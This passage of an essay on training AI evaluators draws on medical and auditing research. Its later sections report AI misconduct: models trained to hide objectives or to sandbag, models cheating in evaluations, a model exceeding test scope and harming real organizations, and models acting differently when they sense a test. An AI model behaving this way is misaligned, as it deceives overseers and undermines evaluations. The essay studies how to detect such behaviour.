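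Other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. Looking at the AI's suggestions was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

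Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove automation bias, but it does not show whether training reduced it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to give untrained physicians both flawed and error-free recommendations.

The 14-point gap is also probably larger than the harm done by the wrong answers. The comparison group received correct recommendations for all six cases, and some of those physicians would have struggled without help. Part of the gap may therefore come from the help they got from correct advice. A third group with no AI recommendations would have separated the two effects.

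People sometimes suggest that AI systems should cite their sources so that users can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could revise their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

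When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the passages seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. No source could really have supported a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug could seem to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked supportive, so the wrong answers with convincing passages may also have been more tempting.

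This result casts doubt on the usual advice on skepticism. The physicians had written down their own answers first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee AI agents, and had also examined the evidence. An evaluator could do both and still be misled if an agent labeled a stopped run "tool timeout" and attached a genuine log entry showing a slow call several minutes earlier. The evaluator would need to ask whether the entry showed why the run stopped or was only about the same subject.

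Showing people several possible answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public answered questions on which an AI model had little confidence. Some saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

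Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into smaller ones and send people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with several kinds of question, but not with tests of whether someone was being deceptive. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An evaluation team that let an agent decide what people should check could have the same problem.

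The participants in that study were not experts, and professional experience may offer some protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct one. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, while time pressure made people rely on it more. The link with experience was a correlation in one small group, but it fits the idea that people need skill of their own before they can resist a wrong answer.

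All these studies used models that are now well behind the best. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to catch.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

A course could make people more suspicious of AI or of developers without making them better at judging when suspicion is warranted. Most of the experiments with AI can't distinguish these two effects, but a study of medical research abstracts comes close.

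In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 567 Japanese primary care physicians to read an abstract whose conclusion either matched the results or overstated them. The physicians rated the conclusion's validity from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating below 5 as doubt. Some of the physicians had led clinical research.

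| | Had led research | Had not led research |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted an overstated conclusion | 71 of 106, or 67% | 88 of 180, or 49% |
| Doubted a sound conclusion | 47 of 94, or 50% | 75 of 187, or 40% |
| d-prime | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The physicians with research experience caught more overstatement, but they also rejected half of the sound conclusions. By the same calculation as for the two evaluators with 100 cases, their discrimination was somewhat better, but the difference in d-prime is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in threshold is about three times its standard error, so research experience clearly went with more suspicion.

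People who choose to lead research may have been more critical to begin with, and leading research is not a course in skepticism. Physicians in the study also reported whether they had ever attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine, which is much closer to such a course. Those who had attended one were no better at recognizing overstatement, after adjustment for other differences. This is weak evidence against workshops in general, because the workshops may have been brief or taken place long ago, and the typical participant spent less than three minutes on the abstract.

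Physicians who had graduated longer ago were worse at spotting overstated conclusions but no different on sound ones, so they seem to have been less able to tell the two apart. Tsujimoto and colleagues think this may be because Japanese medical schools began to teach the evaluation of evidence more widely after 2001. If so, a whole curriculum may have achieved what a workshop didn't, although the older physicians could also have lost the skill over time.

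Among the training methods, the evidence of improved discrimination is strongest for Plumlee and colleagues' two steps, followed by the prompt in Saiewitz and colleagues' experiment. Telling people their skepticism scores made them more suspicious, much as research experience seems to do.

More suspicion can still be useful. Inspectors mainly criticize financial auditors for questioning too little, and an evaluator who accepts every plausible explanation from a developer would do better to question more of them. But anyone running a course for AI evaluators should test graduates on true explanations as well as false ones. If graduates reject more of both, the employer could probably have got the same result by telling staff to flag more cases.

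## Whether ethical sensitivity can be taught and kept

A skeptical evaluator can still mislead people. In the imaginary cyberattack case, an evaluator could judge the four stopped runs soundly and then leave them out of the summary without considering the hospitals that would rely on it. Courses that teach people to weigh evidence don't obviously teach them to notice when an omission could mislead those who rely on their work.

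### Four parts of moral conduct

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued in the 1980s that acting morally takes four things. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, want to do it more than they want other things, and carry it through. These need not happen in order, and a failure in any one of them can make a decent person act badly.

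| Component | In the cyberattack case | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (ethical sensitivity) | Seeing that the wording of the summary affects people outside the room | Whether people raise the issue unprompted in a realistic case |
| Judging | Deciding what the evaluator owes those people, given a confidentiality agreement | Tests of moral reasoning |
| Being motivated | Caring about this more than about the deadline | Questionnaires on values and professional role |
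| Acting | Keeping the four runs in the summary after the developer objects | Seldom measured, except by watching what people do |

Much of the research concerns judging, because Rest devised a convenient test for it. His Defining Issues Test (DIT) presents short dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs. For each dilemma, people rate 12 considerations and rank the four most important, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of points given to considerations based on general moral principles rather than self-interest, other people's approval or respect for the law. If someone ranks principled considerations first and third, those considerations earn 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma.

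DIT scores tend to rise with education, but they are only modestly linked to behavior. The test also presents the dilemma, so it can't show whether people would have noticed it themselves. It may also partly measure political views. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked conservative and moderate students to answer as a left-wing radical would, and their scores went up.

Testing whether people notice ethical issues takes more work. Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague had dental students listen to recorded conversations with patients and respond as if they were the dentist. Raters then scored whether the students had noticed what mattered about the patient and what the dentist owed them. These scores are only weakly related to scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which measures moral reasoning, so a course that improves moral reasoning may do little for sensitivity. An evaluation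 team could build a similar test from a recorded call with a developer's engineers.

### What ethics courses achieve

In 2009, Alison Antes and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found an average improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations. In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies, many of them newer, and found an average improvement of about half a standard deviation. Those are respectable effects for courses that often last a few days, though many of the studies were small or had no control group.

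In the 2009 analysis, courses did better if they used cases, got people to participate and were taught separately from other classes. Johannes Katsarov and colleagues (2022) analyzed 30 studies of research ethics training and found that courses worked best when they involved people emotionally in deciding how to handle a problem. Intellectual discussion of ethical problems, which many teachers regard as the ideal, was significantly less effective.

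The case against lectures isn't settled. *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations* pooled 109 samples from programs that taught empathy to physicians and found an average gain of 0.50. Programs that included direct instruction gained more (0.61) than those without it (0.24), and programs with two teaching methods did better than those with three. Some studies appeared to have gone unpublished, but the standard correction placed the missing ones at the favorable end, whereas the usual worry is that unfavorable results are missing. Empathy is also a doubtful stand-in for ethical sensitivity, because an evaluator who feels for the tired engineers may think less about the hospital.

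Hardly any of this research followed people to see what they did afterward. In a 2016 Cochrane review of 31 studies of efforts to promote research integrity, Ana Marušić and colleagues concluded that the effect of training on misconduct was uncertain, though practical exercises might reduce plagiarism. Antes and others tested trainees in existing research ethics courses at American universities and found that the courses did little to improve ethical decisions and might have made some worse.

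Melissa Anderson and colleagues (2007) surveyed several thousand US scientists about their conduct. Early-career scientists admitted to less misbehavior if their mentors had discussed ethics with them, and to more if their mentors had coached them on professional survival. The misbehavior was self-reported, and ambitious scientists may have sought out mentors who taught survival, but the result fits the worry that apprentices learn whatever their seniors actually teach.

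The best evidence that a class can change conduct comes from two randomized trials by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which university students ate less meat after studying the ethics of eating it. In the original trial, the share of students' campus meal purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while students who had studied another topic stayed at 52%. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites these trials and infers that classes on open-mindedness or attachment to truth might work too. That's possible, but the students had discussed the exact choice they later faced, and nobody with power over them wanted them to choose meat. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had also found that professors who specialize in ethics behave about as well as other professors, so years of thinking about moral questions evidently don't guarantee better conduct.

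### The hidden curriculum

Medical schools teach ethics in class and then send students to hospital wards, where they learn what physicians actually do. In 1994, the sociologist Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks called this second education the hidden curriculum. Hafferty later suggested looking for it in a school's policies, what it grades, where it spends money, and its slang. For example, a school may hold a seminar on dignity while residents use a rude name for patients who keep coming back.

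That same year, Chris Feudtner and colleagues published a survey of 665 students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. 61% had seen a member of the medical team do something they considered unethical, and 62% thought at least some of their own principles had eroded. Students who had witnessed such conduct were more likely to have acted improperly themselves, out of fear of a bad evaluation or a wish to fit in. These students had noticed the problem, so their difficulty was with a later item on Rest's list.

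Moral reasoning may also suffer. It usually improves during higher education, but when Johane Patenaude and colleagues followed medical students in Quebec through their first three years, it did not improve and fell slightly on one measure. *Exploring medical professionalism in undergraduate medical students* reports lower professionalism in the later years of training, but it compared different students at one time, so the older ones may have differed from the start. Students don't always welcome the teaching meant to help, and *Socialization to professionalism in medical schools* reports that some have used the word "cringe" to describe how they feel about it.

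Researchers disagree about whether empathy declines. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues (2009) found that scores on an empathy questionnaire fell in the third year at one American medical school, when students begin working with patients, and a 2011 review by Melanie Neumann and colleagues found declines in most of the studies it covered. But Jerry Colliver and colleagues reexamined 11 studies in 2010 and put the average fall at about 0.2 points on the questionnaires' rating scales. Many students hadn't responded, and those who did were rating themselves, so lower scores may mean that students became more honest about their empathy after meeting real patients.

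The questionnaires have some value. Hojat's group later found that 56% of diabetic patients whose physicians scored high on empathy had good blood sugar control, compared with 40% of those whose physicians scored low, though the study involved only 29 physicians. A small decline in self-rated empathy seems likely, but it doesn't imply that physicians treat people much worse.

AI evaluation teams will also have a hidden curriculum. Whatever they learned in their ethics course, novices will notice whether the colleague who insisted on including an unwelcome paragraph in a report gets the next interesting project.

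### Physicians who got into trouble

If teaching has uncertain effects on conduct, employers might do better to choose the right people. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 physicians whom state medical boards had disciplined with 469 others from the same three medical schools and graduating years. They found unprofessional behavior in the student files of 39% of the disciplined physicians and 19% of the others. After adjustment, physicians with such a record had three times the odds of being disciplined.

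The strongest warning signs were undramatic. Severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance or poor follow-up on patients, was associated with about eight times the odds of later problems, although the estimate was very imprecise. Students with a severely limited capacity to improve after criticism had about three times the odds. Low grades and admission test scores mattered much less. This gives some support to supervised practice, because a supervisor sees over many months whether someone turns up, finishes tedious work and accepts correction.

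It is weak support for rejecting people, though, because discipline is rare. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports 7,942 disciplinary actions in 2015, when the United States had more than 900,000 licensed physicians. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 1% of 10,000 graduates. At Papadakis's rates, 39 of those 100 would have had a record of unprofessional behavior as students, and so would 1,881 of the other 9,900. If schools had expelled all 1,920 students with a record, only about 2% of those expelled would have been people whom boards would later have disciplined. Even if boards disciplined 5% of graduates, that share would be only about 10%.

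A disciplinary record makes more sense as a reason to watch someone closely. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* proposes that license applicants report disciplinary action from medical school so that boards can monitor them more proactively. It is unclear whether anyone can correct the behavior. *Self vs. Other Focus* notes that residency program directors consistently doubt that their own efforts work. Papadakis's study can't resolve this because it didn't compare students who got help with students who didn't.

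An AI evaluation team would have even less evidence to use, because no board disciplines evaluators and nobody has kept comparable records. A lead who catches a junior colleague claiming to have read transcripts they only skimmed should probably recheck that person's work for a while. If it happens again after a frank conversation, the inability to improve is more worrying than the first lapse.

### Whom a test leaves out

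Evaluators make some of their most important moral choices while designing a test, when nothing looks like a dilemma. A team that tests whether a model can break into a large company's network may learn little about the danger to a small clinic with old software and no security staff. Kalkar and colleagues argue that attention to catastrophes has made such omissions more likely. They describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An attack that shut one clinic for a week would fall far below that threshold.

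The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. An auditor could have complied fully with that law without asking about the applicants it did not cover.

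A general course in moral reasoning would be a poor remedy, since the difficulty is in noticing ethical problems. A more direct remedy is to bring in people who would notice them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal for testing whether AI tools are accessible. Disabled people and disability rights advocates would join the team that tries to make a system fail, and the team would also test the system in homes and workplaces. No team can include everyone its findings might affect, and someone still has to decide whom to invite.

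### Publishing over a developer's objection

It takes little ethical sensitivity to notice a moral question when a developer asks an evaluator to remove a finding from a report. The evaluator may have promised confidentiality in exchange for access, and the developer may be right that a detail would help attackers or competitors. But people outside the company may need that detail to judge the risk. Most of the difficulty is in the last two components of Rest's model, motivation and action, especially if the evaluator wants to be invited back.

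An agreement made beforehand can reduce the courage this takes. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the October assessment, METR could tell readers so without breaking a promise, because it had secured that right in advance. METR still found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

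### A shared social world

Many evaluators have friends at the companies they assess, or may want to work there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors.

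*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes people moving between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the organizations that evaluate those companies. Bak-Coleman asks, using a test from METR's own policy, whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies.

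The rules don't cover everything that might fail this test. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who has a pending job offer from the company, or who left it last month, can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer was still no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but neither rule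 covers friendships.

The people who know how to test these models mostly belong to the same small circle. Kalkar and colleagues repeat the warning about a "monoculture", but they also cite a survey whose participants rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. A rule against hiring anyone with friends at a developer would exclude many of the people who could spot that, and their replacements might be easier for the developer to fool.

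Friendly evaluators can also be blunt. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey behind it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This record is hard to reconcile with Gyges's flat "No."

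But those reviews are better evidence against favoritism than against a monoculture. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI is speeding up AI research, but both already thought the question was important. If a whole social circle overlooks something, its members won't argue about it in public. Other professions can become uniform too. Lawrence Ponemon (1992) found that managers and partners in accounting had lower and more uniform DIT scores than junior staff, perhaps because firms promoted people who thought like their bosses.

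Some remedies take little effort. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer, or has a close friend on the team that built the model, could work on a different company's model until the conflict has passed. Before testing begins, a team could also ask someone from outside the field, such as a hospital's security chief, what its test plan is missing. That person probably couldn't tell whether a staff survey was sound or a model was hiding its abilities, so they would have to join the technical evaluators rather than replace them.

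## Whether AI evaluation gives the feedback that judgment needs

A hospital's security chief would have to trust the technical evaluators to spot a model that was hiding its abilities, and it isn't obvious where the evaluators would have learned to do that. Kahneman and Klein trusted professional intuition only where people had practiced with feedback in a regular environment. An evaluator who clears a model may never hear whether the decision was right, because dangerous failures are rare and the developer may replace the model within months, before anyone finds out what it could do.

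An evaluator who hears of no mistakes has only weak evidence of good judgment. Suppose an evaluator clears six models a year for ten years, one in 50 of those models has a serious hidden fault, and one in five such faults is eventually discovered. The evaluator then has about a 79% chance of hearing of no mistakes in that decade. A colleague who clears twice as many faulty models still has a 62% chance. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a clean record is little help in judging which evaluator is better.

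### How soon the answer comes

Much of an evaluator's work gets quicker answers than that.

| Task | When the answer comes | What can blur it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in test software and errors in benchmarks | Minutes to days | The model may have cheated |
| Forecasting what a model will be able to do | Days to a year or more | A better method of testing may raise the score later |
| Judging whether a model has hidden aims or would, on rare occasions, do something catastrophic | Often never | Good behavior fits more than one explanation |

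In the imaginary cyberattack case, the evaluator can rerun a stopped task with a longer time limit and find out the same day whether the software had cut it off. Someone who does this every week should get better at guessing which stops are bugs.

But even a quick, clear score can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model that seems to have completed a difficult task may instead have exploited a flaw in the task. An evaluator who accepted the pass without reading the transcript would then learn the wrong lesson about what the model can do.

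Tests also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer do much to distinguish what new models can do from what older ones could. Harder tasks still do, so a training program would have to keep replacing its practice cases with harder ones.

Forecasts take longer to check but can still teach people a lot. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict what the best AI system would score a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

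An evaluation team could do this on a small scale. Before each evaluation, every member would estimate the chance that the model will complete each task, and the team would calculate Brier scores afterward. With 40 tasks per model and six models a year, a novice would get 240 scored forecasts a year. These would be less informative than 240 independent forecasts, because a model that does better than expected on one task will probably do so on others.

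Feedback on rare behavior is much harder to get. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, an evaluator who reads 300 transcripts has a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At a million sessions a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily. People would probably notice some of those cases, and the evaluator might eventually hear about them. A hidden aim could go unnoticed for much longer, since a model that behaves well because it expects a test may produce the same transcripts as one that would behave well anyway.

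### Auditing games

If the correct answers aren't otherwise available, researchers can build models with known flaws. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the automated scorers that rate answers during training, even where those ratings were mistaken. The training material included invented documents about what reward models supposedly rate highly, such as chocolate in recipes. They also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

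Four teams had three days to look for anything worrying in a model, without knowing its aim or how Anthropic had trained it. Three could examine the model's inner workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The fourth team had roughly the access that outside auditors get in the lightest of Brundage and colleagues' audits. Because only one team had that level of access, its failure could be due to its members as well as its access. But it would be odd to blame a novice's judgment for missing something that experienced researchers missed under the same conditions.

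Anthropic's game had no sound models, so it couldn't measure how often teams would wrongly accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. A secret password restored their full performance, so the team that built them knew which models were underperforming. Models could also have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

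A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbagging models among five. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. That meant they classified only one model correctly, whereas labelling all five sound would have been correct for three.

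The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

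The auditors were suspicious enough, but they could not reliably tell real symptoms from harmless habits, partly because the two looked alike. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked, and the team learned those results before the real game. Taylor and colleagues attribute the later failure to relying too heavily on the same methods. Quick feedback on easy practice cases may have taught the team to trust methods that failed on harder ones, but this is only a guess, because the study had one team of auditors and ten models in all.

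*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released the largest collection of practice models, 56 in all, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited each one 16 times with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right. It found the planted behavior in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another AI wrote varied passages for the audited model to continue.

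Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the auditing agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the evidence from the noise or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A novice could fail in any of these ways, and a senior auditor who read the record of the audit could see which. Learning that would help the novice more than being told only that the answer was wrong.

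### Practicing on planted flaws

In auditing games, as in flight simulators, trainees can make serious mistakes without hurting anyone and then find out what they missed. Taylor and colleagues' first round took 32 person-hours per model, so at that pace a trainee working alone could audit roughly one a week. That is slower than reading short cases, but much better than waiting years for feedback that may never come.

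The games can also teach people to state their confidence and explain their conclusions. To win Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and each of the others no more than 50%. A referee also rated how clear their evidence was, so they would have lost if they had guessed correctly but explained it poorly.

AuditBench would need changes before anyone used it to train people. Every model in it has a planted flaw, so trainees could learn to expect one every time, much as junior financial auditors do from cases that always contain a misstatement. The 56 models share 14 behaviors, so a trainee who had found flattery in one model would look for it in the next. AuditBench also allows ten guesses, which is too many for someone who will eventually have to sign one conclusion.

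Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by training models either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent found up to 86.6% of the behaviors planted through documents, but the tool helped much less with those planted through conversations. So an auditor can become good at finding traces of the planting method. Anthropic's game has a similar weakness, since its training data included documents about the preferences that the model was trying to satisfy. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, an auditor would have no such documents to find.

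Planted flaws could be harder or easier to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing and left no written plan to find. A model that began underperforming on its own might leave such a plan, but it might also adapt when someone tried to bring out its real abilities, which these models didn't do. No published study appears to test whether people who practice on planted flaws get better at finding natural ones.

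Natural failures can become practice cases once someone discovers them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. (This was separate from the four incidents Anthropic disclosed in its own testing.) A trainee could read all 43 transcripts and be scored on identifying the nine.

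The reasons for the behavior would be harder to score. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' knowledge that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An instructor can't mark a trainee's answer to that question right or wrong when the two organizations that investigated the incident haven't settled it.

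### What people learn from working with AI

Some people become very good at one kind of AI detection without taking a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five participants who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to seem human. The five beat most of the detection software in the study. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features that software struggles to assess.

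They had no special training and got no feedback during the study, but they had probably had a lot of feedback beforehand. People who ask an AI for a draft know that an AI wrote it, so every draft was a labeled example. Evaluators who read transcripts all day become similarly familiar with how models normally write and act, which should help them notice anything unusual. But nobody labels the transcripts in which a model was hiding something, so evaluators can't learn to recognize that in the same way. The models in the study are also old now, and the words that identified their writing may not identify the writing of newer models.

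People also seem to get better at checking facts with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Unaided accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of people had more experience, though some of the gain may have come from weaker participants dropping out. Between those rounds, showing people the sources an AI assistant had found raised their accuracy on the hardest sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. In the later round this no longer helped, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Evaluators may stop benefiting from a tool that helped them as novices, so a team should retest its tools as people improve.

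No one can look up whether a research proposal is good, at least not for years, and experts agree about proposals less often than about facts. For TASTE, a test of judgment about AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by about ten points, so the exact order of the models means little.

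The 77% measures agreement, not accuracy, since nobody carried out the rival proposals to see which worked better. Agreement would be lower on ordinary choices, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that researchers felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

Discussion probably helped the researchers agree. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterward among strongly held preferences, although part of that increase comes from leaving out the weaker ones. Some disagreements came from misreadings, which a conversation can fix. The researchers may also have been rushed. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong put the total time at about ten minutes per proposal.

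An evaluation team that used its seniors' verdicts as an answer key would face the same problem. Before scoring any novices, it could have several seniors judge the same doubtful transcripts separately. If the seniors agree only three-quarters of the time, a novice who disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Models that notice the test

When a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, what evaluators see is a poorer guide to what it does later, and this is becoming a practical problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*,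 2026).

A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on it. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI judge linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an evaluator can't tell how much to discount a clean transcript. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

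The effect can also change between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it, but it cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Still, an evaluator who had learned from Fable 5.1 that such a line makes no difference would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

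Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned behavior as well as testing, which may be why it had an effect.

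Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. For good behavior, evaluators need a way to find out whether it continued after release. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, and evaluators could turn such records into feedback. Before release, they would write down how often they expect the model to ignore a restriction in real use. Three months later, they would compare that figure with the actual rate. This would work only for behavior common enough to count, and outside evaluators would need the developer to share its records.

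## What a training pathway for AI evaluators and auditors would contain

The records a developer keeps after releasing a model would mostly help people who already know how to evaluate one. Newcomers have a few courses and fellowships, which last weeks or months and largely teach research skills.

ARENA, a London course for people who want to do technical AI safety work, lasts about five weeks and spends roughly one of them on evaluations. Applicants need programming skills and some university mathematics, and participants work through exercises in pairs with help from teaching assistants. MATS, a research fellowship of about three months, gives each fellow a mentor. According to MATS, its auditing stream offers one or two hours of individual mentoring a week, and the mentors want strong analytical writers. Sample projects include writing standards for auditors' access and designing a body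 to oversee auditors, which a fellow could do very well without ever seeing an audit.

*International Programme on AI Evaluations* outlines a plan for another program, with about three months of online study and a week in Valencia in May 2026, at roughly 20 hours a week. It was mainly meant for graduate students and people who might hold decision-making posts. Small teams finish by designing and running an original evaluation with expert mentors. A participant recalls in Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* that more than 600 people applied for 40 places.

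Such programs can count their alumni's papers and jobs, but no published study appears to test whether graduates judge doubtful transcripts better than other people. The Valencia program could test this by admitting borderline applicants by lottery, then having all of them, admitted or not, judge the same transcripts a year later.

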